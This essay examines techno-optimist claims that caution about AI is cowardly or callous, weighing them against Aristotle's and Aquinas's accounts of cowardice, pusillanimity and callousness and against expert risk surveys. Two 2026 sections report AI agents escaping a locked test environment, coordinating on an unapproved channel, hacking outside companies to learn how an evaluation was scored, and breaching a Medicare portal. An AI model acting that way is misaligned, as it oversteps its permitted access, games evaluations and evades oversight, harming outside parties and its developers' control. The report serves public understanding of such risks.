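# Techno-optimist charges that caution about AI is cowardly or callous

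## What do techno-optimists accuse AI caution of?

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that societies should rarely hold it back. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence became its main focus. Some researchers, executives and politicians want to slow or set conditions on the development of the most capable AI systems because they think these systems could do very great harm. Techno-optimists dispute the size of the danger, but many also object to caution on moral grounds. They say that people who urge it are timid and that they fail the sick and the poor by delaying progress that would help them.

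Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which today come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In this report, AI caution means any position that would slow, condition or stop the development of frontier AI for the sake of safety. Its most determined opponents belong to a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement's exact origins are unclear, but the earliest known reference to it is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. The best known of them, "BasedBeffJezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Members of the movement want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. They generally consider the risk that AI will wipe out humanity negligible, and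 they expect free markets to contain any risk better than governments could. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists.

Advocates of caution ask for very different things. The mildest proposals are rules on transparency and testing, which would require a company to pause only if it failed the tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, favoured such rules even before the security incidents of summer 2026, but thought a general slowdown premature. Others want governments to prepare ways to slow development together, in case the need arises. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants society to have the option of stopping before automated AI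 research runs out of control. An accusation that fits a permanent ban may not fit a testing requirement, and the accusers seldom specify which they mean.

Techno-optimists accuse people who are cautious about AI of cowardice and callousness. The first charge is that caution comes from fear or a lack of ambition. The second is that it lets people die whom AI could have saved, and keeps poor people poor. Neither charge implies the other, since a timid person may still grieve for patients who go without a cure, and a callous person may not be afraid. Judging whether someone fears AI too much requires a view of how dangerous it is, and judging the second charge also requires an estimate of what AI would deliver, how soon, and to whom.

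### Fear and smallness of spirit

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of both complaints. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published it in October 2023 as a creed of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". He was close to e/acc at the time. Reporters at 404 Media noted that he had the movement's acronym in his Twitter handle and linked to two of its anonymous leaders, and BasedBeffJezos comes first in his list of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The two creeds are not identical, though. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's statements but objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human existence.

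Andreessen lists bravery, courage, risk and "leaps into the unknown" among the values of techno-optimists. He writes that he and his allies are not "primitives, cowering in fear of the lightning bolt". He is describing techno-optimists and leaves the reader to infer who does cower, though people often quote the line as an insult to the cautious.

In a later passage on "the enemy", Andreessen comes closer to a direct accusation. He describes a sixty-year campaign of "demoralization" against technology and life, waged under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "Precautionary Principle". The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for restraint when an activity may cause serious harm, even if the harm is unproven. He then quotes at length from Friedrich Nietzsche on the Last Man, a figure who has given up striving, "makes everything small", and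 takes care that even his work does not hurt him. The complaint here goes beyond fear, since the Last Man is comfortable and his fault is wanting too little.

Techno-optimists might argue that technology accounts for nearly all the improvement in human living standards, and that if people had followed the precautionary principle, they would have forgone almost all of it, beginning with the control of fire. On this view, anyone who now wants to hold back the most promising technology so far must be more afraid than the danger warrants or less ambitious than earlier generations. The argument is weakest where it moves from past technologies to AI. Frontier AI may or may not be like electricity in the relevant respects, and Andreessen asserts the likeness more than he argues for it. His general premise is that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.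 Someone who doubts that this holds for superintelligence disagrees with him about the facts, and the doubt isn't obviously a sign of cowardice.

Vice President JD Vance took a milder version of the complaint into American policy. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he called the usual response to new technology at such conferences "too self-conscious, too risk averse" and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA, repeats his warning that a new industrial revolution will not come if overregulation "deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He asked Europeans in particular to show "optimism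 rather than trepidation" (Alabama Public Radio, 2025).

Vance objected to excessive caution, and to governments' caution more than individuals'. He said that not all worries about safety should "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read the speech as a stronger attack on caution, and its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of risk-averse regulation. A month later Vance told an audience in the United States that "We shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence". Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025) shows that he was talking about the fear of losing jobs, so the line is poor evidence of what he thinks about people who fear a catastrophe.

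### Deaths and poverty

Andreessen's complaint about lost lives is much blunter. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the common causes of death that it could fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have prevented a death "is a form of murder". This makes whoever slows AI answerable for those deaths as a killer is. Taken literally, "any deceleration" includes a three-month delay for safety testing as well as a permanent ban, and the claim doesn't allow for a delay that saves more lives than are lost.

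The part about poverty rests on economics. Andreessen holds that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in the developed world and resources are limited, which leaves technology as the only lasting source. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a new technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, and the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, a delay would take far more from the public than from the companies. It would also hurt the poorest most, since Andreessen wants to raise everyone in the world to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold. Andreessen Horowitz still promotes these ideas. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss, among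 other things, how technology can support marginalised communities.

Andreessen makes the charge of callousness, as distinct from the charge of killing, when he writes about experts. He accuses the "ivory tower" of holding "luxury beliefs" and of "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences". On this view, people who are healthy and well off can wait for AI, and do not notice who cannot. This seems to be the more serious form of the complaint, because someone could reject the comparison with murder and still think that comfortable people give too little weight to a cancer patient's next two years.

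Andreessen is inconsistent about how much blame he assigns. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, and he describes those who hold the ideas as "captured", suffering from resentment and in need of help out of a "labyrinth of pain". But in the same passage he accuses fashionable elites of a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death. Murderers, nihilists and victims of a bad idea deserve different treatment. Andreessen probably used "murder" to make readers feel how serious these uncounted deaths are, without having a settled theory of who is guilty of them.

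His firm invests in technology companies, many of which would gain from light regulation. That financial interest is a reason to check his premises, but it does not refute them.

### Bad forecasts and self-interest

Opponents of AI caution make two further accusations, often mixed with those about fear and callousness. The simpler one is that cautious people are bad forecasters. People who lack neither courage nor compassion can still be badly wrong about a danger, because evidence can mislead even those who weigh it honestly.

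The other charge is that established companies ask for safety rules in order to burden smaller rivals. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates. Vance made this accusation too, saying in Paris that the loudest demands for regulation very often come from companies that already have an advantage in the market. He urged governments to ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. This charge is hard to reconcile with the charge of timidity, because an executive who invents a danger to keep out competitors is not frightened of it. Critics can make both accusations against a large and mixed group, since some members may be scared and others scheming, but if they accuse one person of both, they have to explain how the two motives combine.

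### The calls for pacing in 2026

When Andreessen wrote, the typical target of these charges was an academic, an activist or a regulator, but in 2026 many of the people calling for restraint were building the technology. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leading proponent of acceleration. After the incident, he said that the company had paused its training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

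A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that automated AI research might accelerate beyond human control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The Decoder lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Most employees of the companies did not sign. An early count that thezvi reprints, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the share who signed at 9.8 percent for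 Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its DeepMind division.

One OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, told his "accelerationist followers" that he stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease" and would fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. He evidently expected to be accused of abandoning the sick, and he accepted that abandoning them would be serious.

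According to thezvi, who supports the letter and has little patience with its critics, hostile replies called it a step towards international tyranny or attributed it to profit-seeking or delusion. On 12 September Amodei published his own call to pace the frontier, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within a year. Six days later the commentator Sharp (2026) answered in *Some of All Fears* that "some people are just crazy". He described today's AI leaders as "jittery and off-putting" zealots with high IQs and little experience of the world beyond San Francisco, and compared them unfavourably with the computer pioneer Robert Noyce, a preacher's son and varsity athlete. On 28 September *Time* also ran an opinion piece by Kumar S (2026), *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

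Sharp's essay mixes arguments about forecasting with personal criticism. Much of it is about forecasting. He points out that Amodei and colleagues thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, that several people must authorise a nuclear launch, and that large banks keep backups that can't be reached through any network. Readers can check these reasons for thinking the danger is smaller than advertised. But he also invites readers, through his remarks about jitters and athletes, to discount the warning because of the temperament of the person giving it. Sharp grants that the people he criticises may be sincere and well-intentioned, so he is not accusing them of a cynical bid for regulation.

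In these texts, Andreessen, Vance and Sharp do not use the word "coward". They write of fear, trepidation, hand-wringing and jitters, and leave readers to infer cowardice. "Crazy" and "captured" even point away from cowardice, because we do not usually blame people for symptoms of an illness. The charge of small-mindedness is called pusillanimity, from the Latin for smallness of soul, but mostly philosophers use that word. Andreessen comes nearest to the idea, but relies on Nietzsche to express it.

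## What are cowardice, timidity and pusillanimity?

Words such as "trepidation" and "hand-wringing" imply a fault of character without defining one. The fullest definitions come from Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, and Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who adopted much of Aristotle's ethics. Both treat a vice as a settled disposition, so one frightened decision does not make someone a coward. Aristotle also says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that fear itself is not a fault, because people earn praise or blame for being disposed to feel emotions such as fear or anger well or badly, not for simply feeling them.

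### The doctrine of the mean

In Aristotle's doctrine of the mean, a virtue of character lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness. A person becomes cowardly by running from everything, and rash by fearing nothing and going to meet every danger.

Aristotle's mean is the amount that suits the particular person, which can be close to either extreme, so he is not simply advising moderation. He gives the example of a trainer deciding how much food an athlete should eat. If ten pounds are too much for a person and two are too little, it does not follow that the trainer should order six. Six pounds may be too little for Milo, a famously strong wrestler, and too much for someone who has just begun to exercise. Aristotle calls the right amount the mean "relatively to us". He does not mean that each person may choose their own standard, since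 a trainer can be wrong about what Milo needs.

Aristotle says that people can feel fear, confidence, anger or pity too much or too little, and that the right way is to feel them at the right times, towards the right objects and people, with the right motive and in the right manner. Sometimes the right amount of fear is very large. He adds that virtue is a mean by definition but an extreme "with regard to what is best and right". So a person who has judged a danger correctly has no reason to move towards the view of people who have judged it wrongly. If one camp wants no restraint on AI and another wants a permanent ban, the doctrine of the mean gives no support to a policy halfway between them.

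Finding the mean takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle has no formula for this and compares it to medicine and navigation, where practitioners must consider what suits the occasion. When he discusses anger in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that nobody blames a person who strays only a little from the mean, and that it is hard to put into words how far is too far.

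Envy, theft and murder are wrong by definition, so they have no mean, or right amount, and Aristotle says the same of cowardly action. Anyone who calls a decision cowardly is therefore claiming to have already compared the fear with the danger, and the accusation is justified only if that comparison is correct. Andreessen's remark that slowing AI is a form of murder raises a similar problem, because it treats delay as an act with no right amount, when people disagree about how much delay, if any, would be right.

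### Fear and confidence

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes courage as a mean with regard to fear and confidence. People can fear the wrong thing, or fear the right thing in the wrong way or at the wrong time. A man who dreads flying but drives home drunk fears the wrong thing. A woman who finds a lump and is too frightened to see a doctor fears the right thing in the wrong way. Motive matters too, because the brave person stands firm for the sake of something noble. Aristotle thinks a man who seeks death to escape poverty or heartbreak is closer to a coward.

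Cowardice is the vice of fearing what one should not, or more than one should, and acting on that fear. Aristotle's coward also lacks confidence and is "a despairing sort of person". Fear and confidence are distinct, because someone may estimate a danger accurately and still have too little confidence that anyone can do anything about it. Timidity is a settled tendency towards too much fear or too little confidence, and is milder than cowardice. Aquinas uses the word more broadly, and his translators note that "cowardice" would better translate the vice he calls fear or timidity.

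Aristotle's idea of courage is narrower than the modern one. Strictly, it concerns death in battle, which he considers the noblest danger, and he extends it to shipwreck and disease only with reservations. He also says that a man who fears insult to his wife and children is not a coward. This suggests that fear for other people is not cowardice in the strict sense, although it can still be exaggerated.

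Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), gives a more usable rule for deciding when fear is a fault. People use reason to rank the evils they should avoid and the goods they should pursue. Fear is a fault when it makes someone avoid an evil that they ought to endure for a more important good. It is no fault when avoiding the evil is also reasonable, as with evils that people cannot withstand and would gain nothing by enduring. A person who hands money to a robber for fear of death does nothing wrong, because life matters more than money. Someone who does a serious wrong to escape a beating is at fault, but less so than if they had done it without fear, since what people do out of fear is less voluntary. On this rule, a critic who calls a fear excessive has to say what good the frightened person is giving up and show that it outweighs the danger.

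Too little fear is also a fault. Aristotle says that a person who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be a kind of madman, and he repeats a report that the Celts were like this. Aquinas traces fear to love, because people fear only what threatens something they love. In *Question 126. Fearlessness*, on the Catholic site New Advent, he concludes that fearless people either love life less than they should, are too proud to believe they could be harmed, or do not understand the danger. He excuses those who do not understand it if they could not have known better. However, Paytas argues in *Be Not Afraid* (2021) that people who put themselves in harm's way out of love or duty, with no urge to hold back, show something more excellent than courage. This argument praises people who take a risk upon themselves for a good reason, and it offers little support for being unafraid because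 one has not examined the danger.

Rashness is the vice of too much confidence in the face of danger, and it is usually called recklessness when the danger falls on others. Aristotle regards the rash man as something of a pretender, who is eager for danger beforehand but draws back when it arrives, whereas brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when the time comes. In *Of Daring*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas approves of acting quickly after thinking and condemns acting quickly before. He also rejects the objection that daring deserves blame only when it hurts someone, because the harm is an effect of the vice and does not define it. A gamble can therefore have been rash even if it succeeded, and by the same reasoning a precaution can have been sensible even if the danger never came.

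A techno-optimist who points to past panics about new technology may resemble either of two kinds of people who, according to Aristotle, only look brave. Sanguine people are confident because they have won many times before and think that nothing can happen to them, and they run away when things go badly. Professional soldiers are confident because they have learned from experience that many alarms in war are false, but they are the first to flee when the danger is greater than they expected. Experience of false alarms is real knowledge, but it is useful only if the present alarm is of the same kind.

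### Smallness of soul

Pusillanimity, or smallness of soul, is declining great things that one deserves or is fit to do. Aristotle contrasts it with greatness of soul, which his translator W. D. Ross renders, a little misleadingly, as "pride". Great-souled people deserve great things, above all honour, and know it. Vain people claim more than they deserve, while small-souled people claim less and so "stand back even from noble actions and undertakings". Someone who deserves little and claims little has neither fault. Aristotle thinks that vain and small-souled people are mistaken rather than malicious, but he considers smallness of soul more common and worse than vanity.

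Andreessen borrows Nietzsche's Last Man to make this complaint. But Aristotle does not demand constant activity. His great-souled man holds back unless a great honour or a great work is at stake, and he faces great dangers but does not seek out trifling ones.

Aquinas focuses less on what people deserve than on what they can do. He says pusillanimous people refuse to attempt what is within their power, and cites the Gospel parable of the servant who, out of fear, buried his master's money instead of trading with it. Presumption is the opposite fault, attempting what exceeds one's powers. In *Question 130. Presumption*, also on New Advent, Aquinas says that greatness of soul depends on the proportion between aim and ability, not on the size of the aim. A presumptuous person may therefore aim lower than a great-souled one and still attempt more than they can do. Aquinas also counts what people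 can do with others' help as, in a sense, within their own power.

To tell pusillanimity from prudence, one therefore has to know whether the person could have carried out the rejected project with the help available, not just how grand it was. If no one has attempted anything similar, the accuser may know no more about this than the accused.

Aquinas names two causes of pusillanimity: people do not know what they are capable of, often because they have been too lazy to find out, and they fear failing at something they wrongly think is beyond them. This fear need not be a fear of death, which is one reason he does not treat pusillanimity as a kind of cowardice. Pusillanimity can even come from pride, when someone clings to a low opinion of themselves against the evidence. But hesitation alone does not make someone pusillanimous. Moses and Jeremiah both hesitated to accept the office God gave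 them, and Aquinas defends them on the ground that they were not obstinate about it.

Two of his remarks would please a techno-optimist. He quotes Pope Gregory the Great as saying that people who hold back from helping their neighbours by preaching are guilty in proportion to the good they might have done. He also ranks pusillanimity as graver in kind than presumption, because it withdraws people from what is good. But he says that the pusillanimous harm others only by omission. His ranking also compares the two faults as such, so it does not settle a case in which the presumptuous attempt could kill other people.

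### Callousness

Callousness is failing to be moved, as one should be, by the suffering or death of others. In setting out the doctrine of the mean, Aristotle lists pity among the feelings that people can have too much or too little of, though he does not name callousness there. The opposite of callousness is therefore too much pity. A nurse so upset by one patient that she neglects six others feels too much pity, or lets it affect her in the wrong way.

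Behaviour alone does not show whether someone has the right amount of compassion. *A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) points out that compassion involves concern for other people's well-being as well as conduct. A company that donates medicine purely for publicity helps the sick without compassion. A doctor who treats the patients she can save after an earthquake, and leaves others to die, is not necessarily callous. She would be callous if she cared less about their deaths than she should.

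The charges of cowardice and callousness are independent because courage governs fear and confidence, while compassion governs pity. An officer may walk calmly into gunfire and care nothing for the villagers caught in it. Aristotle noticed that some men who are cowards in war are generous with money. A strict Aristotelian might reply that the officer is not fully brave, since full virtue needs practical wisdom, which would also correct his lack of pity. But that reply is about complete virtue, whereas most accusations are about ordinary failings, and a person can plainly have one of these without the other.

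If Aquinas is right that fear comes from love, a person who cares about others will fear for them. Someone who is unafraid of a danger to strangers may be brave or well informed, or may not care much about them.

### Does every virtue lie between two vices?

Modern philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine of the mean is true. J. O. Urmson defended it in 1973, and Rosalind Hursthouse attacked it in 1981. Her main target was Urmson's account, according to Martin in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*. Hursthouse thinks it would be a strange coincidence if each virtue had exactly two opposing vices. Koehn (2012), in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, describes her best-known example, the "fearless phobic", who is terrified of mice, the dark and enclosed spaces but not of death, pain or injury. Hursthouse says that this person fears the wrong things, and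 that it is misleading to call the fears too many or too few. The philosophy blog post *More on the Mean* (2006) points out that if a virtuous person fears three things and the phobic fears three different things, the phobic has the right number of fears but still fears the wrong things.

Howard Curzer answered Hursthouse's objections one by one in 1996. A defender of Aristotle could reply that the phobic makes two mistakes, fearing mice too much and death too little, which only seem to cancel out when added together. Koehn argues instead that "too much" and "too little" make sense only in relation to a purpose, and that the mean is whatever is enough for that purpose. An archer can hold the bow too high or too low and draw the string too tight or too slack, and can make both kinds of mistake in a single shot. On this reading the mean is often a range rather than a point, just as there is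 no single correct amount to eat for dinner. Martin reads Aristotle as saying that there are at least two vices, not exactly two. *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples* (Colgrove, 2024) extends the defence to honesty, fair-mindedness and patience, which critics had put forward as virtues without a pair of vices.

*Two Doctrines of the Mean* (2006), from the same blog, reports that Hursthouse later called the doctrine a "whacky" piece of pseudoscience. But in the essay where she said this, she also praised Aristotle for seeing that people can go wrong in several respects, such as the object of a feeling or its timing. Both sides therefore accept his list of ways to fail, and a charge of cowardice requires little more. Her objection shows that "too afraid" is often too vague. Someone who worries about rude chatbots but never about engineered pandemics may need different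 fears, and telling them to be less afraid would not help.

### Can a policy or a society be timid?

Vance's complaint in Paris was mainly about governments, and governments do not feel fear as people do. Baddorf and McKay argue that organised groups which can outlast some of their members, such as companies, governments and clubs, can still have virtues and vices. On their account, a group can have a virtue without having a mind of its own, if it has a fairly broad and stable disposition that imitates the individual virtue. The disposition must do the same job as that virtue, as when a brave organisation works out what to do about a danger and then does it. It must also be directed at the same things, in the way that a government's official position on immigration can have the same content as a person's belief.

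An institution can have a trait that its members lack. Baddorf and McKay describe a church committee that is closed-minded because of social pressure, although every member is open-minded. A licensing board could be timid in the same way if it punished staff for approvals that went wrong but never for delays, even though each official might be brave in private life. Sceptics doubt that such features amount to character, and prefer to explain them by the institution's rules and the people who work there. On either view, the practical remedy is usually to change what the board punishes.

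A whole society is a harder case, because it may have no procedure for making decisions. Baddorf and McKay limit their theory to clearly organised groups, but *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* proposes that even disorganised groups can have the vice of irresponsibility. If that is right, a society could perhaps be timid as well, but an accuser would need evidence of a lasting pattern across many decisions, not just one cautious law.

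A policy has no dispositions, so it can be timid only in the sense that timid people would choose it. Brave people may also choose it because they have misjudged the danger, and then the policy needs correcting, not anyone's character.

### Telling a cautious act from a cowardly motive

Suppose a surgeon declines to remove a tumour lying against a major artery. The operation is the patient's only chance of a cure, but it could kill her. The refusal is cautious, but whether it is cowardly depends on why the surgeon refused.

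Aristotle distinguishes between doing what a virtuous person would do and being virtuous. In his example from grammar, a person can write a correct sentence by luck or at someone else's prompting, but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a just act is one that a just person would do, but the person who does it is just only if they choose it for its own sake and from a firm character. The distinction also applies to faults. A cowardly surgeon may refuse an operation that a brave one would also have refused, and misreading a scan may lead a brave surgeon to refuse wrongly.

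Colleagues can review a surgeon's decision to operate or refuse by looking at the odds, the alternatives and the patient's wishes. To judge the surgeon, they need to ask other questions, and the answers may reveal a fault in her whichever she chose.

| Fault | Question about the surgeon | A sign that she has it |
|---|---|---|
| Cowardice | Did a misplaced or excessive fear decide the matter? | She refuses because a death would spoil her record. |
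| Timidity | Does she regularly overrate danger, or underrate what her team could do about it? | She turns down many operations that equally skilled colleagues perform safely. |
| Rashness | Is she more confident than the evidence allows? | She agrees before reading the scans, because her last twenty operations went well. |
| Pusillanimity | Could she do it, with the help available, and does she refuse from a low opinion of herself that she has never checked? | She has the skill, but leaves every difficult case to others. |
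| Presumption | Is the operation beyond her powers, even with help? | She operates although only a specialist team could do it safely. |
| Callousness | Does the patient's suffering weigh with her as it should? | She refuses and gives no thought to what will happen to the patient. |

Motives are hard to see, but a colleague can ask what would change the surgeon's mind. Suppose the hospital stopped publishing the death rate of each surgeon's patients. This wouldn't change the patient's chances, so a surgeon who had refused for the patient's sake would still refuse. If she now agreed to operate, she had probably refused out of fear for her reputation. Suppose instead that a new scan showed that the tumour was clear of the artery. A prudent surgeon would reconsider, and one who looked for a new excuse would give her colleagues reason to suspect her. If she refers the patient to a more experienced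 team after refusing and follows the case, she is unlikely to be callous.

Even clear proof that the surgeon refused to operate out of cowardice would not show that anyone should operate. If the operation was hopeless, refusing was the right decision, even though the surgeon made it for a bad reason.

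## Is it cowardly to fear advanced AI?

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so people who fear it cannot check whether they are too afraid the way a surgeon can before an operation, by studying the scan and finding out how similar patients fared. They rely instead on experts' estimates and on what existing AI systems do. Whether their fear is cowardly also depends on whose lives they fear for and what they are willing to lose by voicing it.

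### Expert estimates of a catastrophe

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is himself alarmed about AI, reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance at 10 percent or more. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

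The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round that ended on 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and for a world of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

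| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures concern mass death, a less extreme outcome than extinction. They also depend heavily on how fast AI advances, so someone who expects rapid progress has reason to be several times as afraid as someone who doesn't. Panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before one that large could happen. They answered about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped.

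Some alarming results use a much lower bar for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, and five of them more than 10 percent even with practical countermeasures. But a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause that. The five also included environmental harm and unemployment, so the headline numbers are weaker evidence about losing control of AI than they seem.

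Individual researchers have given higher estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he was speaking of the next ten years and called current risks low. Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two still higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date.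 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says he isn't worried.

All these numbers are judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Conference authors know how AI works but have no special skill in forecasting, and most of those invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, and admits that her write-up of the 2022 round was terse. The choice of respondents can also change the answer greatly. Researchers had answered 5 percent to one question, but the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent to a very similar one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes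 the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

Even the lower estimates are high for a danger of this size. If the panel's median estimate for rapid progress is right, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is one in twenty, and few people would call a passenger timid for refusing to board a plane with those odds of crashing. Someone who is sure that everyone will be dead within three years is far more afraid than the median forecast supports, and is probably mistaken. But to show that most people who worry about AI fear it "more than they should", a critic would need better evidence about the danger than anyone now has.

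### The runaway agents of 2026

The breakout at OpenAI in July is the most direct recent evidence about loss of control. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, writes that something similar happened at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the OpenAI case in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

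Sceptics accept that these things happened but interpret them differently. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) considers the Medicare breach evidence that the real danger from AI is mundane, and thinks the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan says where he believes the real risks lie.

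Ordinary security measures would surely help against agents like these. But unlike ordinary intruders, who come from outside, the ones in July were the company's own product. They cooperated through a channel nobody had approved and ignored limits their makers had set. So there is now some evidence for the fear that AI systems will pursue a goal by forbidden means. The fear that they will try to rule or kill people needs further support, because these agents were apparently pursuing a test score.

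### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that fear of an AI apocalypse is excessive. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward showmanship and are a poor way to find the truth.

Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the scenarios in which it destroys humanity "preposterous", including one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He objects that such stories treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it needs knowledge of the world that it can get only by observation and experiment. Even a machine that reasoned perfectly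 about cancer would have to wait for the cells to grow. Pinker had also argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being clever is different from wanting power. Humans often combine the two because evolution made them competitive, he wrote, but engineers need not build machines that way.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that he needs only a common-sense idea of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He grants that progress will level off one day but sees no reason for that to happen just below the human level. He responds to the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity by arguing that different mental abilities tend to go together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI models.

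Alexander also reviews Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022 the two argued about whether larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which struggled to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 then solved such problems easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's reply, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

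Alexander is clearly right about progress, and Pinker's record is a reason to discount his expectation that AI will stay limited. But whether a system smarter than people would kill them also depends on its aims, how much it can do without human help, and whether people can stop it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Someone could agree with Alexander about the direction and still think the world will have decades to adapt.

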